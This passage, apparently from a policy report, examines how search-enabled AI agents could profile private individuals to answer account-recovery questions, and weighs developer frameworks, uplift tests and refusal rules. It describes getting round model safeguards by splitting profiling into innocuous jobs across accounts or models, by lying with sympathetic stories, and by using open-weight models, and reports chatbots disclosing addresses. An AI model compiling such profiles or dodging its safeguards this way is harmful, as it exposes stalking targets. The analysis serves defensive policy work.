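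NIST takes some of this into account. It requires services that send codes by phone to offer another method, because some places have poor coverage, and says these services shouldn't stop several members of a family from registering the same phone. For people without documents, the identity-proofing volume by Temoshok and colleagues describes "applicant references", who can vouch for someone's identity or circumstances, such as homelessness. That seems fairer than a quiz, but it needs trained staff, and a provider with millions of customers may not want to pay for them.

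For someone with no phone and no second email account, a recovery code on paper is probably the best substitute. It costs almost nothing, and research can't reveal it. But people lose paper, especially if they move often or have nowhere safe to keep it, and a violent partner can find it. That partner may also be the recovery contact, so Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues are right to require providers to let customers review and change their contacts.

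Strict recovery rules can also lock out legitimate users. IDPro, an association for people who work on digital identity, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the login devices and the backup codes loses the account for good. That is tolerable for a collection of old comments, but much less so for a pension. A bank can instead ask the customer to come to a branch with an identity document, which IDPro notes doesn't eliminate fraud but is much harder to attack on a large scale. An agent can research a thousand customers in an afternoon, but someone still has to visit a branch with a forged document for each of them. This check is hardest on customers who live far from a branch or have no document to bring, some of whom also have no phone.

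## What AI developers and public institutes test and permit

Companies that build search-enabled agents decide what those agents may look up about a stranger and which abilities to test before a release. Some developers publish a frontier safety framework, in which they set thresholds for the most dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards if a model crosses one. OpenAI has two such frameworks, and neither has a threshold for research on private individuals.

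### Thresholds for catastrophes

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation such as election interference, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI wrote the newer document to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so it evidently thinks neither requires a threshold for personal data or surveillance.

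The lists may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework*. Two days later, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, recorded a change to the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

OpenAI probably leaves out personal data because each incident does too little harm. The harms it considers severe include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If each stolen email account cost its owner $500 (an invented figure), an attacker would need two million accounts in one incident to reach $1 billion. A stalker usually pursues one person, so a thousand stalkers would count as a thousand small incidents. OpenAI does list crimes against individuals under loss of control, but that category covers a model that commits something like assault, extortion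 or theft on its own initiative, not a user who asks an agent to find a former girlfriend.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria for tracking a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Using AI to look people up arguably meets three of them. Grok's answers to reporters make the risk plausible, a study with volunteers could measure it, and the harm is irremediable when a violent ex-husband learns an address. Whether the risk is "net new" depends on whether a lower price for the same information counts, since the profiling experiments found little that a patient person couldn't also find. The risk does not meet the figures for severity in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

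Leaving personal data out is reasonable in a document about catastrophes, but it means that no test result on personal data would oblige the company to act under these frameworks, even if an agent found the right maiden name for 90 percent of strangers. The frameworks do cover cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity, and the rating required stronger safeguards. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

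OpenAI's middle tier for cyberattacks comes closest to covering account takeovers. It applies to models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and researching victims is one such bottleneck. But the tier concerns automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" and the discovery of software flaws. An email account that someone can get into by giving a pet's name isn't a hardened target, and help with known attack methods can fall into the lowest tier.

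The tiers for biological weapons fit even less well. A model that only gathers public information belongs in the lowest tier, because an expert still has to interpret the results and the hardest work comes after the reading. But gathering public information about a private person can be harmful by itself. For example, an agent that works out someone's commute and family home from café posts gives a stalker most of the information they need.

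The fixed baseline in the biological tiers would transfer well to account recovery, however. To reach the middle tier, a model must give a novice meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stranger with those tools could answer the recovery questions of 20 people in 100, and that three generations of models raise this to 30, 40 and 50. Each generation adds only 10 to the one before, which might look acceptable every time, but the third is 30 above the 2021 baseline.

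OpenAI also thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand for much harmful manipulation, because the harm depends on how people use a model. This partly applies to searches for information about people too. A developer can notice an account that researches a thousand people in an afternoon, but one question about one person looks much the same whether a stalker or an old school friend asks it.

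### What a model may tell a stranger

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told them to turn down anyone who asks for a person's private or sensitive details, even when those details can be found on the web. This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor businesses that build products on the models can switch it off. OpenAI illustrated it with four kinds of request:

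| Request | Response OpenAI wants | Value for account recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A mayor's office phone and email | Give them | Almost none |
| The mayor's personal mobile number | Refuse, offer the office contact | Little, unless the attacker can also intercept texts |
| Contact details for estate agents in one town | Give them | Almost none |
| Email and home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and card details of a company's staff | Refuse the private details, suggest another way to make contact | High where checks draw on records |

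In these examples, what the model should share depends mainly on the type of fact and the person's public role, and much less on the user's purpose. The user who asks about the company's staff wants to propose a business partnership, which sounds harmless, but OpenAI still wants the model to withhold the staff's home addresses. OpenAI also considers a flat refusal a mistake here, because the model could help the user approach the company another way. When a model provides personal data, it should cite a source if possible. A source might have helped the customers to whom chatbots gave wrong phone numbers.

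None of the four requests is for a typical security answer. Few people would call a high school mascot sensitive, and asking for somebody's mother's maiden name looks like a question about family history. OpenAI is right that sensitivity "depends in part on context", but a model that receives one innocent-looking question has little context.

The company makes an exception for text that the user supplies, which a model may summarise, translate or classify even if it contains restricted content. The model may not infer missing parts or fetch restricted content from a link. The company reasons that a user who already has the text gains little. This reasoning is weaker for re-identification, because in the attack on Hacker News accounts, models mostly summarised posts that the attacker already had and compared the summaries.

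On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values, including harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to the old version in philosophy and practice. OpenAI now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information when describing what root-level rules are for. It also tells models not to get round a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. That wouldn't necessarily stop the profiling agent described earlier, because the researchers' software, not the model, split up the work.

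All of this describes intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI says in *Privacy designed with intelligence* that it fine-tunes models to reject requests for private information even when the data is online. Yet ChatGPT gave Matt Novak his own former address and phone number.

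Other developers divide the responsibility differently. xAI's terms of service forbid users to violate a person's privacy with Grok, but Grok has still given home addresses to reporters. Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's rules of action. A model that relies more on judgement could, in principle, refuse to name someone's school when the conversation suggests stalking, but a convincing lie could also deceive it.

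### Leaking a user's data and gathering a stranger's

Public institutes have begun to test how agents handle personal data, but they have not yet tested what matters most for this report. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint test from June 2026 by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, processing a refund and booking a flight. The files contained information the agents needed to keep from some recipients, including passwords, health details and plans to sue a business partner.

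Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times per agent. A language model played the user and, with different instructions, also graded each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria. In Singapore's version, 16.7 to 58.3 percent of the runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. In Korea's version, the range was 15.0 to 35.0 percent.

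Agents that completed their tasks correctly often mishandled data. In one task, a pushy customer with a late laptop order asked for the supplier's details and prices. Two agents met every criterion for correct work in Singapore's runs of this task, but none of those runs was fully safe.

In the Singapore and Korea test, the agents already had the data, and the institutes checked whether it reached the wrong person. A profiling test would give the agent only a name and check what it collects. An agent could do perfectly in the first test and still compile a stranger's relatives, schools and former addresses, because it would be giving them to the user who asked for them. In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), OpenAI likewise promises customers of its always-on agents protection for their own information, but the people those customers look up need a different kind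 of protection.

The refund task is related to account recovery because the agent, like a help desk, had to establish who the customer was before it acted. If companies give that job to AI agents, impostors will try to persuade the agents to reset passwords or reveal account details.

Baek and colleagues also solved a scoring problem that would arise in a profiling test. An agent that never sends an email can't leak a password in one, so they marked safety criteria as not applicable when the agent never took the relevant action, and left them out of the safety score. For one agent in Korea's runs, this removed 19.1 percent of the safety criteria for one set of tasks. In a profiling test, a model that refuses to search and a model that searches and fails would both return nothing, but only the refusal would be evidence about the model's safeguards.

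### No shared benchmark

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem et al., July 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers who build AI for investigators have no standard open benchmark for comparing open-source intelligence (OSINT) systems. More than twenty of the studies named invented facts as a problem, but only one measured how often an OSINT system produced them from start to finish, reporting 4 percent under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. Researchers had tested agents only in settings where nobody tried to mislead them.

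The review mainly covers intelligence and security work, and Palmieri and colleagues selected the studies partly by expert judgement, so another team might have chosen differently. The evidence on private individuals is somewhat better, because the profiling and re-identification experiments counted wrong facts and wrong names. But each group used its own participants, stopping rules and definition of a fact, so nobody can rank the agents by comparing the published percentages.

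Palmieri and colleagues illustrate how much the form of a test matters. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91 percent and human experts averaged 72 percent. Another group tested models on an analyst's actual workflow of sorting incoming reports, searching further and writing up the findings. No model wrote reports or complex descriptions of attackers good enough for analysts to accept. Counting facts in a profile is similarly weak as a test of whether someone can get into an account.

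### Designing an uplift test

An adequate test would measure how many real recovery questions a person and an agent can each answer about the same strangers. The volunteers should range from people with busy public profiles to people who are barely online, since results for computer scientists are a poor guide to results for a school secretary. The people with the most to lose are the hardest to include ethically. A woman hiding from a former partner shouldn't have to risk a new file about herself to make the sample representative. A volunteer's consent also doesn't cover the mother and uncles whom an agent would look up to find a maiden name.

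The test would need far more people than the 10 to 30 in most of the profiling experiments. Take the numbers invented earlier for Nora Pell, with success rates of 15 percent by hand and 21 percent with an agent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 640 volunteers for each method. They could manage with fewer by trying both methods on everyone. The number needed is then roughly

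n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − u²))² / u²

where u is the uplift and d is the share of volunteers for whom only one of the methods works. If the agent alone succeeds for 8 percent and the person alone for 2 percent, u is 0.06, d is 0.10 and n is about 215. The drawback is that every volunteer then goes through two investigations.

Researchers must also have the correct answers recorded before the test, so that volunteers don't count near misses as correct. Because a file of real security answers would be useful to thieves, volunteers could store the answers on their own computers, locked against later changes, and score the guesses there. They should record both the true fact and what they would type into the form. Otherwise, if someone gives their bank a false answer, a search that finds the true one would be scored as a failure.

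The overlap between the two methods gives a rough estimate of how many answers can be found on the web, although nobody can prove that a fact is absent from it. In the example above, the person succeeds for 15 percent of volunteers, the agent for 21 percent, and both for 13 percent. The method ecologists use to estimate a fish population from two catches gives 15 × 21 / 13, or about 24 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because this calculation is correct only if the two searches succeed independently, and a name that is easy for the person to search is also easy for the agent.

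The human searchers need the same time per target and the same instructions about when to stop as the agent. They should use ordinary search tools with AI-written answers turned off. Asking people to research strangers' lives is uncomfortable, and they can't delete what they learn as a computer can. Professional investigators are used to confidentiality, but they don't represent amateurs, such as teenagers, so the study probably needs a supervised group of beginners as well.

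The same model should also try the questions without search, which shows how much it remembers from training. This test raises the fewest ethical problems, though each query still sends a volunteer's name to the developer unless the model runs locally. Testing with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get, while testing with them off comes closer to what someone could do with an open-weight model. For a closed model, outside researchers would need the developer's help to remove the safeguards, and they would then be responsible for a very capable tool for finding people. One attempt isn't enough in either case, because the model may do better with a better set-up. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt as a lower bound.

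Baek and colleagues reduced the risk of real damage by running most of their agents' tools on local imitations. That is difficult when the agent has to search the real web. A saved copy of the relevant pages would make the test repeatable, but it would also preserve pages that a volunteer or a relative may later want removed. Testing on invented people would avoid the privacy problem, but the researchers would have to put information about them on the web, and would therefore decide how easy they are to find.

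The cost per correct answer should include failed attempts. Publishing that figure helps criminals budget, although several earlier studies have published similar ones. Researchers should also count wrong answers and record separately when the agent mistook someone else for the volunteer. That person never consented, and identifying them would be a further intrusion, so it is enough to record the error and delete the rest.

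A developer should decide before the test which result would change its plans. Suppose it promises to restrict these searches if the uplift reaches 8 percentage points, and the study of 215 volunteers finds 6. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points, so the true uplift could easily be above the threshold. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, and a developer that followed the same practice would have to restrict the searches. Any threshold implies that some number of extra victims is tolerable, which is unpleasant for a company to put in writing. An average also counts a stolen email account the same as the discovery of where someone is hiding, so the threshold should be much lower for home addresses than for pets' names.

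## Which refusal rules can be defended

Even with a perfect uplift test, a developer wouldn't know when its model should decline to look someone up. The model usually has only a name and a question, and a tenant with doubts about a landlord may type the same words as a man looking for a woman who left him. Most positions in the debate are based on one or more of five simple rules.

### Five rules

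The open rule lets a model find and report anything that is lawfully public. The best argument for it is that anyone may read a public page, take notes and talk about what they found, and people with money can already hire an investigator. A model that refuses therefore mostly holds back people who can't afford one.

Under a blanket ban, the model declines all research on private individuals. The person being researched has no say in the search and usually never learns of it. A wrongly refused user can try another route, but once a stalker has an address, nobody can take it back. The ban is also easy to explain, and users can't get around it by inventing a more convincing reason for their request.

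Under a fact list, a model refuses to give anyone a few dangerous facts about private individuals, such as home addresses and daily movements. A stranger could use these facts to find someone in person. A developer can test whether its model follows the list, and the model can still help with most ordinary research. OpenAI's rule against giving out private or sensitive details comes closest to this.

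Under the purpose test, the model's answer depends on why the user seems to want the information. A florist and a violent ex-husband can want the same address, and this is the only one of the five rules designed to distinguish between them.

The profile limit allows single lookups but stops a model from compiling many facts about one private person. Compiling is what an agent adds to a search engine. People have looked up single facts online for decades, but few would piece together a stranger's commute from months of café posts.

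### Contextual integrity

The profile limit makes sense only if a collection of facts can do harm that the separate facts don't. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, the philosopher Nissenbaum (1998) gave the best-known explanation of how it can. People share information under the norms of a particular setting. Patients tell doctors about their bodies, and borrowers tell loan officers about their debts, without feeling that anyone has invaded their privacy. Nissenbaum used the term "contextual integrity" for information moving in line with those norms. She held that breaking them violated privacy even if the information was neither secret nor intimate.

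Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, breaks a flow of information into five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it passes (in confidence, say, or for money). In an invented example, a family places a wedding announcement in the local paper in 1975, giving the bride's maiden name. The neighbours read it, and the family expects readers to enjoy the news and perhaps send a card. Fifty years later, an agent finds the name in the paper's archive for a stranger who wants to get into the bride's son's bank account. The bride and the name are the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed. The name's publication in 1975 therefore doesn't settle whether the stranger should have it.

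Nissenbaum gave two reasons in 1998 for treating aggregation as a new flow of information. Compiling a profile nearly always moves facts out of the settings where people shared them, and the profile reveals things that no single fact did. Her 2019 article retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later a guest remarks that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer, but anyone who hears both can infer that it was the guest. Nissenbaum concludes that the norms for the raw facts don't automatically cover what someone infers from them. On this view, people who let strangers see their café posts haven't agreed to let a stranger work out their weekly timetable from them.

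Nissenbaum answers the open rule in the same way. Its defenders point out that the information is already out and that the people it describes made no effort to hide it. She replies that these defenders are vague about what people agreed to. Shoppers accept that others in the queue can see into their carts, but they haven't agreed to somebody recording every cart and selling the list. She compares this to copyright, which lets an author publish a book without giving up control over copying it.

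Surveys suggest that many people think this way. In *Privacy of Public Data*, Martin and Nissenbaum asked respondents to rate scenarios about facts from public records, such as marital status and property ownership. The ratings depended on the kind of fact, who it was about, where it came from and who received it. These results undermine the claim that people stop caring once something is public, though they don't prove the respondents right.

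When a new flow of information breaches existing norms, Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the norms, then asks whose interests the flow affects, which moral and political values are at stake, and whether the flow serves the purpose of the setting. Public records, for example, exist partly to keep government accountable, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* points out, and land records let people check who owns a building. Unlike a stalker, a tenant who looks up a landlord uses the records for that purpose.

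Contextual integrity leaves a lot of room for argument. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis predicts that judges who applied it would tend to side with companies, because companies can pay for better arguments about what the norms are. An AI developer would be in an even stronger position, since it would be judging its own product. Mireshghallah and Li also call the framework difficult to put into practice, and cite a test in which GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39 percent of the time. GPT-4 is old, but newer models have the same basic problem. The request and the search results show whom the request concerns, what type of fact the user wants and which page holds it, but only the user's claims indicate who will receive the information and on what terms. This makes contextual integrity more useful for writing fixed rules in advance than for judging each conversation,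 and it counts against the purpose test.

### Six requests

The rules differ most clearly when applied to the same people:

- A woman wants to know what strangers can find out about her. She should get everything, including her own address, because she can't ask for the removal of something she doesn't know about.
- A genealogist wants a great-grandmother's maiden name. He should get it, although the request is less innocent than it looks. That name is also the mother's maiden name of his grandparent, who may be alive and have a bank account.
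- A tenant wants to know whether a landlord really owns the flat and has a history of court disputes. She should get that, but not the landlord's school run.
- An abuse survivor asks whether a violent former partner has moved nearby. She should get an answer, if anyone could be sure who she was.
- A stalker tells the same story about a woman who fled from him. He should get nothing.
- A journalist wants to know who runs an anonymous account that sends threats. The victims have a strong interest in the name, but an agent may name the wrong person, and it would do the same work for a company hunting a whistleblower.

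The table shows how a model would respond under each rule, with the clear mistakes marked.

| Request | Open rule | Blanket ban | Fact list | Purpose test | Profile limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own exposure | Helps | Declines (wrong) | Leaves out her address (wrong) | Helps | Declines (wrong) |
| Great-grandmother | Helps | Helps only if the ban exempts the dead | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Landlord | Helps, school run included (wrong) | Declines (wrong) | Helps | Helps | Helps |
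| Survivor | Helps | Declines (wrong) | Declines (wrong) | Helps | Helps |
| Stalker | Helps (wrong) | Declines | Declines | Helps (wrong) | Helps (wrong) |
| Journalist | Names a suspect | Declines | Names a suspect, unless the list covers names | Names a suspect | Probably declines |

All of the open rule's errors harm the people being looked up, while all of the blanket ban's errors harm users. The purpose test makes only one mistake in six, but that mistake harms the person in the most danger. Anyone who learned which stories work could also get past it. The profile limit also fails in the stalker's case, because he needs only one fact and the rule allows single lookups.

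Users who are wrongly refused know it and can complain, but people whose address went to a stalker rarely find out how he got it. A developer that adjusts its rules in response to complaints will therefore hear mostly about refusals, and will probably move towards the open rule without deciding to.

The survivor and the stalker type the same words, so no rule that depends only on the conversation can be right about both. The developer has to choose between the errors. Let s be the share of people telling this story who are lying stalkers, D the harm when a stalker gets the location, and R the harm when a survivor doesn't. Declining does less harm if

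s × D > (1 − s) × R, which means s > R / (R + D)

If a wrongful disclosure is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the model should decline once about 2 percent of these users are stalkers. If the two are equally bad, it should decline only when more than half are. A wrongful refusal may leave a survivor in serious danger because she doesn't know that her former partner lives round the corner, so it isn't absurd to treat the two as equally bad.

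Nobody has measured s. The hostile questions in the study of chatbots and abuse described earlier can't be used to estimate it, because they aren't a sample of what people ask chatbots. They also came from people who sounded like abusers, while the relevant people here sound like victims.

The developer can reduce R without increasing D. A model that declines can still explain how to ask the police, a court or a domestic violence service, which can check who she is in ways that a chatbot can't. It can also help her plan for the possibility that he is nearby. Even yes-or-no answers about the neighbourhood can reveal roughly where he is, because eleven of them, each halving the area, would narrow a circle with a 25 km radius to about one square kilometre.

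### Data that is already for sale

People-search sites sell home addresses cheaply. In 2013 a stalker bought an American judge's address for less than $2 and later shot at the judge's house. The trade is older than the web. Nissenbaum recounts that in the 1990s San Diego County sold a CD-ROM with the names, addresses, birthplaces and birth dates of 1.25 million voters, enough to answer two common security questions for all of them. It's fair to ask whom a chatbot protects when it declines to repeat information that anyone can buy.

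In the formula for the survivor and the stalker, easy availability makes the choice of rule less important, but it doesn't favour the open rule. Suppose that 80 percent of stalkers could get the address from other sites. The expected harm from the chatbot answering then falls by 80 percent. But the survivor can use the same sites, so the expected harm from declining also falls by 80 percent, and the threshold for s doesn't change.

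The two won't cancel exactly. Stalkers may be more persistent than survivors, or more willing to pay. But some people act on impulse and would give up if finding an address took twenty minutes and a credit card. No experiment has measured how many, and the case for refusing addresses depends heavily on that number.

The objection is also weaker for inferred facts. A people-search listing typically gives a person's addresses and relatives, but not a timetable of their movements worked out from holiday photos and café posts.

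Governments have sometimes responded to the public availability of personal data by restricting its source. After the actress Rebecca Schaeffer's murderer traced her through driver records, public anger led to a federal law that limited the sale of those records. Sherman (2023), in *People Search Data Brokers, Stalking, and ‘Publicly Available Information’ Carve-Outs*, blames years of stalking and abuse on brokers who scrape public records, and wants policymakers to step in. The objection that refusals are pointless because the data is for sale is a good argument for regulating the sale.

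### Open-weight models and disguised requests

Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's instructions, and such models were among the best at naming people in the invented interviews. Refusals by the large companies' chatbots therefore won't stop an organised criminal who wants to research a thousand people. A bank would be making a serious mistake if it relied on those refusals to protect its customers' maiden names.

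A refusal can stop a jealous former partner. If the app on his phone refuses, he would have to get another model running, connect it to a search service and perhaps pay for both. Some people will do that, and it gets easier every year. If somebody packages an unrestricted agent as a free app, most of this protection disappears.

An open-weight agent also needs someone else's search service to find pages about a person whose details it didn't memorize in training, and those pages have to exist. Limiting searches at the service and removing pages at the source therefore work on every model, including those that never refuse.

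With closed models too, an attacker can disguise profiling by splitting it into small jobs that look like office work, as the profiling agent described earlier did. A developer that judges each message separately will miss this. It could instead count how many facts about the same private individual an account has asked for over a day or a month. That should catch a careless attacker, but a careful one can spread the jobs across several accounts or several companies' models so that no single account's history contains the whole profile.

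Plain lying is harder to deal with because the logs don't reveal it. The fact list works best against it, since an address stays on the list however convincing the user's story is.

### Honest users and names already found

Most people who look someone up presumably mean no harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 requests about a private individual comes from someone dangerous, and that a model declines 90 percent of the dangerous requests and 10 percent of the others. It then turns away about 111 honest users for each dangerous one it stops. That may be acceptable if the typical honest user wanted to find an old school friend, but much less so if many were checking a landlord or a carer for an elderly parent.

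A narrow rule blocks fewer honest requests for each harmful one it stops, which is the main reason to refuse only a short list of facts instead of imposing a blanket ban. Many honest people need to know whether a builder has a licence, but few need the current home address of a private individual who hasn't given it to them, and those who do, such as process servers, often have an official route.

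Refusals can also come too late. In the AgentDoxx tests, models often withheld a name that their own search had already returned. Withholding the name still has some value in a chat app, where the user may see only the final answer. But customers who build their own agents often run the search tool themselves, and their software keeps the results whatever the model writes, so a refusal at the end withholds almost nothing from them.

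A rule on personal facts should therefore apply before the search as well as after it. The developer can have the model decline to send the query, or can run its own search tool and strip listed facts from the results before the model reads them. Filtering suits home addresses and phone numbers, which have recognisable formats, but it wouldn't work well for maiden names, which look like any other surname. The filter must also classify the person as private or not, and it will sometimes strip the address of a shop named after its owner.

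### Measures beyond refusal

Limits on volume are aimed at attackers who want many victims. If a service let each account research five private individuals a day, one account would need 200 days to cover a thousand people. An attacker in a hurry could open 200 accounts at $20 a month, which would add $4 per target to the roughly $3 cost of an agent run. A patient attacker could use each account for the whole month, reducing the extra cost to about 13 cents per target. Free accounts would add no cost. The limit therefore does more to give other defences time to work than to make attacks expensive, and it doesn't stop a stalker with one target. It should count people rather than questions, and exclude the dead so that genealogists don't quickly reach it.

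Every rule that mishandles the case of the woman checking her own exposure would get it right if she could prove that she is the person she is asking about. Personal facts can't serve as that proof, because an impostor could use the ones he has to collect the rest. California's deletion system offers a better model. According to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, a separate state agency checks that the user lives in California, and the deletion platform stores only the result. An AI company could likewise use an outside verifier and never see an identity document.

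Verification leaves two problems. A verified Nora Pell may receive facts about another Nora Pell, because the agent can't always tell them apart. Companies may also use verification as an excuse to collect more information. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a California order in August 2026 required the broker LocateSmarter to make its opt-out easy and stop asking for more information than the request needed.

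Monitoring can detect patterns that don't show in a single conversation, such as an account that asks about the same woman every few days for two months. It is probably the best available measure against a stalker who asks harmless-looking questions. But a survivor keeping track of a dangerous man produces much the same pattern, so a person should review the case before the company acts. The company should first restrict the account's searches, not report the user to the police.

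Monitoring also creates records, and a survivor's former partner would want one that shows whom she has been looking for and from where. Mireshghallah and Li found that in 2025 Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them, and kept the safety scores for up to seven.

### California's deletion platform

Removing personal data at the source works whichever model an attacker uses, and California has the most ambitious system for it. Under the Delete Act, a 2023 law on data brokers, Californians have been able since 1 January 2026 to send a single deletion request to all registered brokers through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), and brokers have had to process those requests since 1 August, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026). Jaworski notes in *Is Your Business a Data Broker?* that four states have data broker laws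 but only California has a universal deletion system.

CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the procedure. A resident enters details such as a name, email addresses and phone numbers, and can add a car's identification number or a phone's advertising ID. DROP turns these into hashes. Brokers download the hashes, hash their own records the same way and look for matches. When they find one, they have 45 days to delete all non-exempt data they hold on that person, and they must also delete any they collect later. If the details fit several people, a broker may keep the records but can't sell or share them.

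Two hashes match only if the original text was identical, which is also a problem with stored security answers. Brokers have to standardise their records before comparing hashes, and they may still fail to delete a record filed under an email address that the resident gave up in 2012. "Record not found" can mean that the broker has no record of the person or that it failed to match the one it has.

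More than 550,000 people, about 1.4 percent of the state's population, had signed up by early October 2026. CalPrivacy reports that at least one broker deleted data for 99 percent of them, and that 100 or more brokers did so for 70 percent. It describes these as results from the first three months, although the brokers' duties had begun only two months earlier. These are good results for a new system that depends on more than 650 reluctant companies.

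They don't show how much harder people have become to find. An agent needs only one page with the right address. If ten sites list it and each has a 90 percent chance of deleting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy remains is 65 percent. A simple test would have an agent look for volunteers' addresses before and after they use DROP, but nobody appears to have published one.

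The larger gap is that the law lets brokers keep information that comes from public records. Property and marriage records are among the best sources for home addresses and maiden names, so brokers can still hold much of the information needed to answer security questions. The law also doesn't cover newspaper archives or a grandmother's Facebook page.

The figures depend on what brokers report, and independent audits don't start until 2028, according to Jaworski. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warned in September that some brokers had put false or mistaken information in their registrations. Brokers must disclose in those registrations whether they have shared data with developers of generative AI. If a developer trained a model on a record before the broker deleted it, DROP won't remove it from the model.

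Brokers have a strong reason to comply. The penalty is $200 per request per day, and Barnes & Thornburg's *California’s DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026) calculates that a broker that ignored 5,000 matching requests for 45 days could owe $45 million. The industry has asked for limited enforcement in the first year. Lawmakers have instead voted to shorten the cycle from 45 days to 30, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

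Until 1 January 2027, an ordinary business that receives a deletion request has to delete what it collected from the customer but may keep what it got from third parties. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) says that a related law will then extend the right to cover both. The change should reduce what thieves can find in a breach more than what an agent can find by searching.

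### Rules that survive

The open rule fails because its errors all harm people who can't see them happen. The blanket ban also fails, since a narrower rule would prevent the same harms without turning away the tenant and the woman checking her own exposure.

A rule against revealing a short list of facts about living private individuals is defensible. The list should cover current home addresses, daily movements and the real name behind a pseudonym, and users who have proved that they are the subject should be exempt. A tenant could still get a landlord's business address. The case for this rule depends on a meaningful number of stalkers asking an ordinary chatbot and giving up, or at least slowing down, if it declines. It also depends on survivors having someone else to ask. Where the police don't answer and there is no domestic violence service, refusals harm survivors much more, and the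 rule may do more harm than good.

If the rule covers pseudonyms, the model must also refuse the journalist. Journalists check a name before they print it, so a wrong guess would probably do less harm with them than with most other users, but the model can't tell who is a journalist. The main reason to cover pseudonyms is that a smaller share of identifications is expected to be correct when writers are careful and when many of the targets have no match on the web. If agents turned out to be nearly always right about cautious writers, fewer bystanders would be wrongly identified, but the rule would still be worth having because whistleblowers would be in more danger.

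The profile limit works well alongside the fact list, because someone can infer a listed fact from several unlisted ones. It should exempt requests about the dead and requests from users verified as the subject, and it should count requests across conversations. The limit depends on most honest users needing only a few facts about a private individual. This seems likely, but only developers could confirm it, using their own logs. The limit also works only if developers can tell when two requests concern the same person.

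A model should refuse to help when a user states a harmful purpose, but a sympathetic story shouldn't get a user help with anything on the list. For example, a user who says he wants to frighten his former girlfriend should get no help finding her. Considering stated purposes is worthwhile only if some people reveal bad intentions, and the hostile questions that researchers collected from web forums suggest that they do.

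None of these rules would stop someone from asking for a mother's maiden name or a first school, since each is a single lookup of a fact that isn't on the list. Adding these facts to the list would frustrate genealogists, and an attacker could still find them in the records that California's law exempts. It makes more sense to leave them off and expect services to stop accepting them as proof of identity. That expectation is also a factual assumption, and as long as Nora Pell's email provider still asks for her mother's maiden name, leaving it off the list helps genealogists but puts her account at risk.
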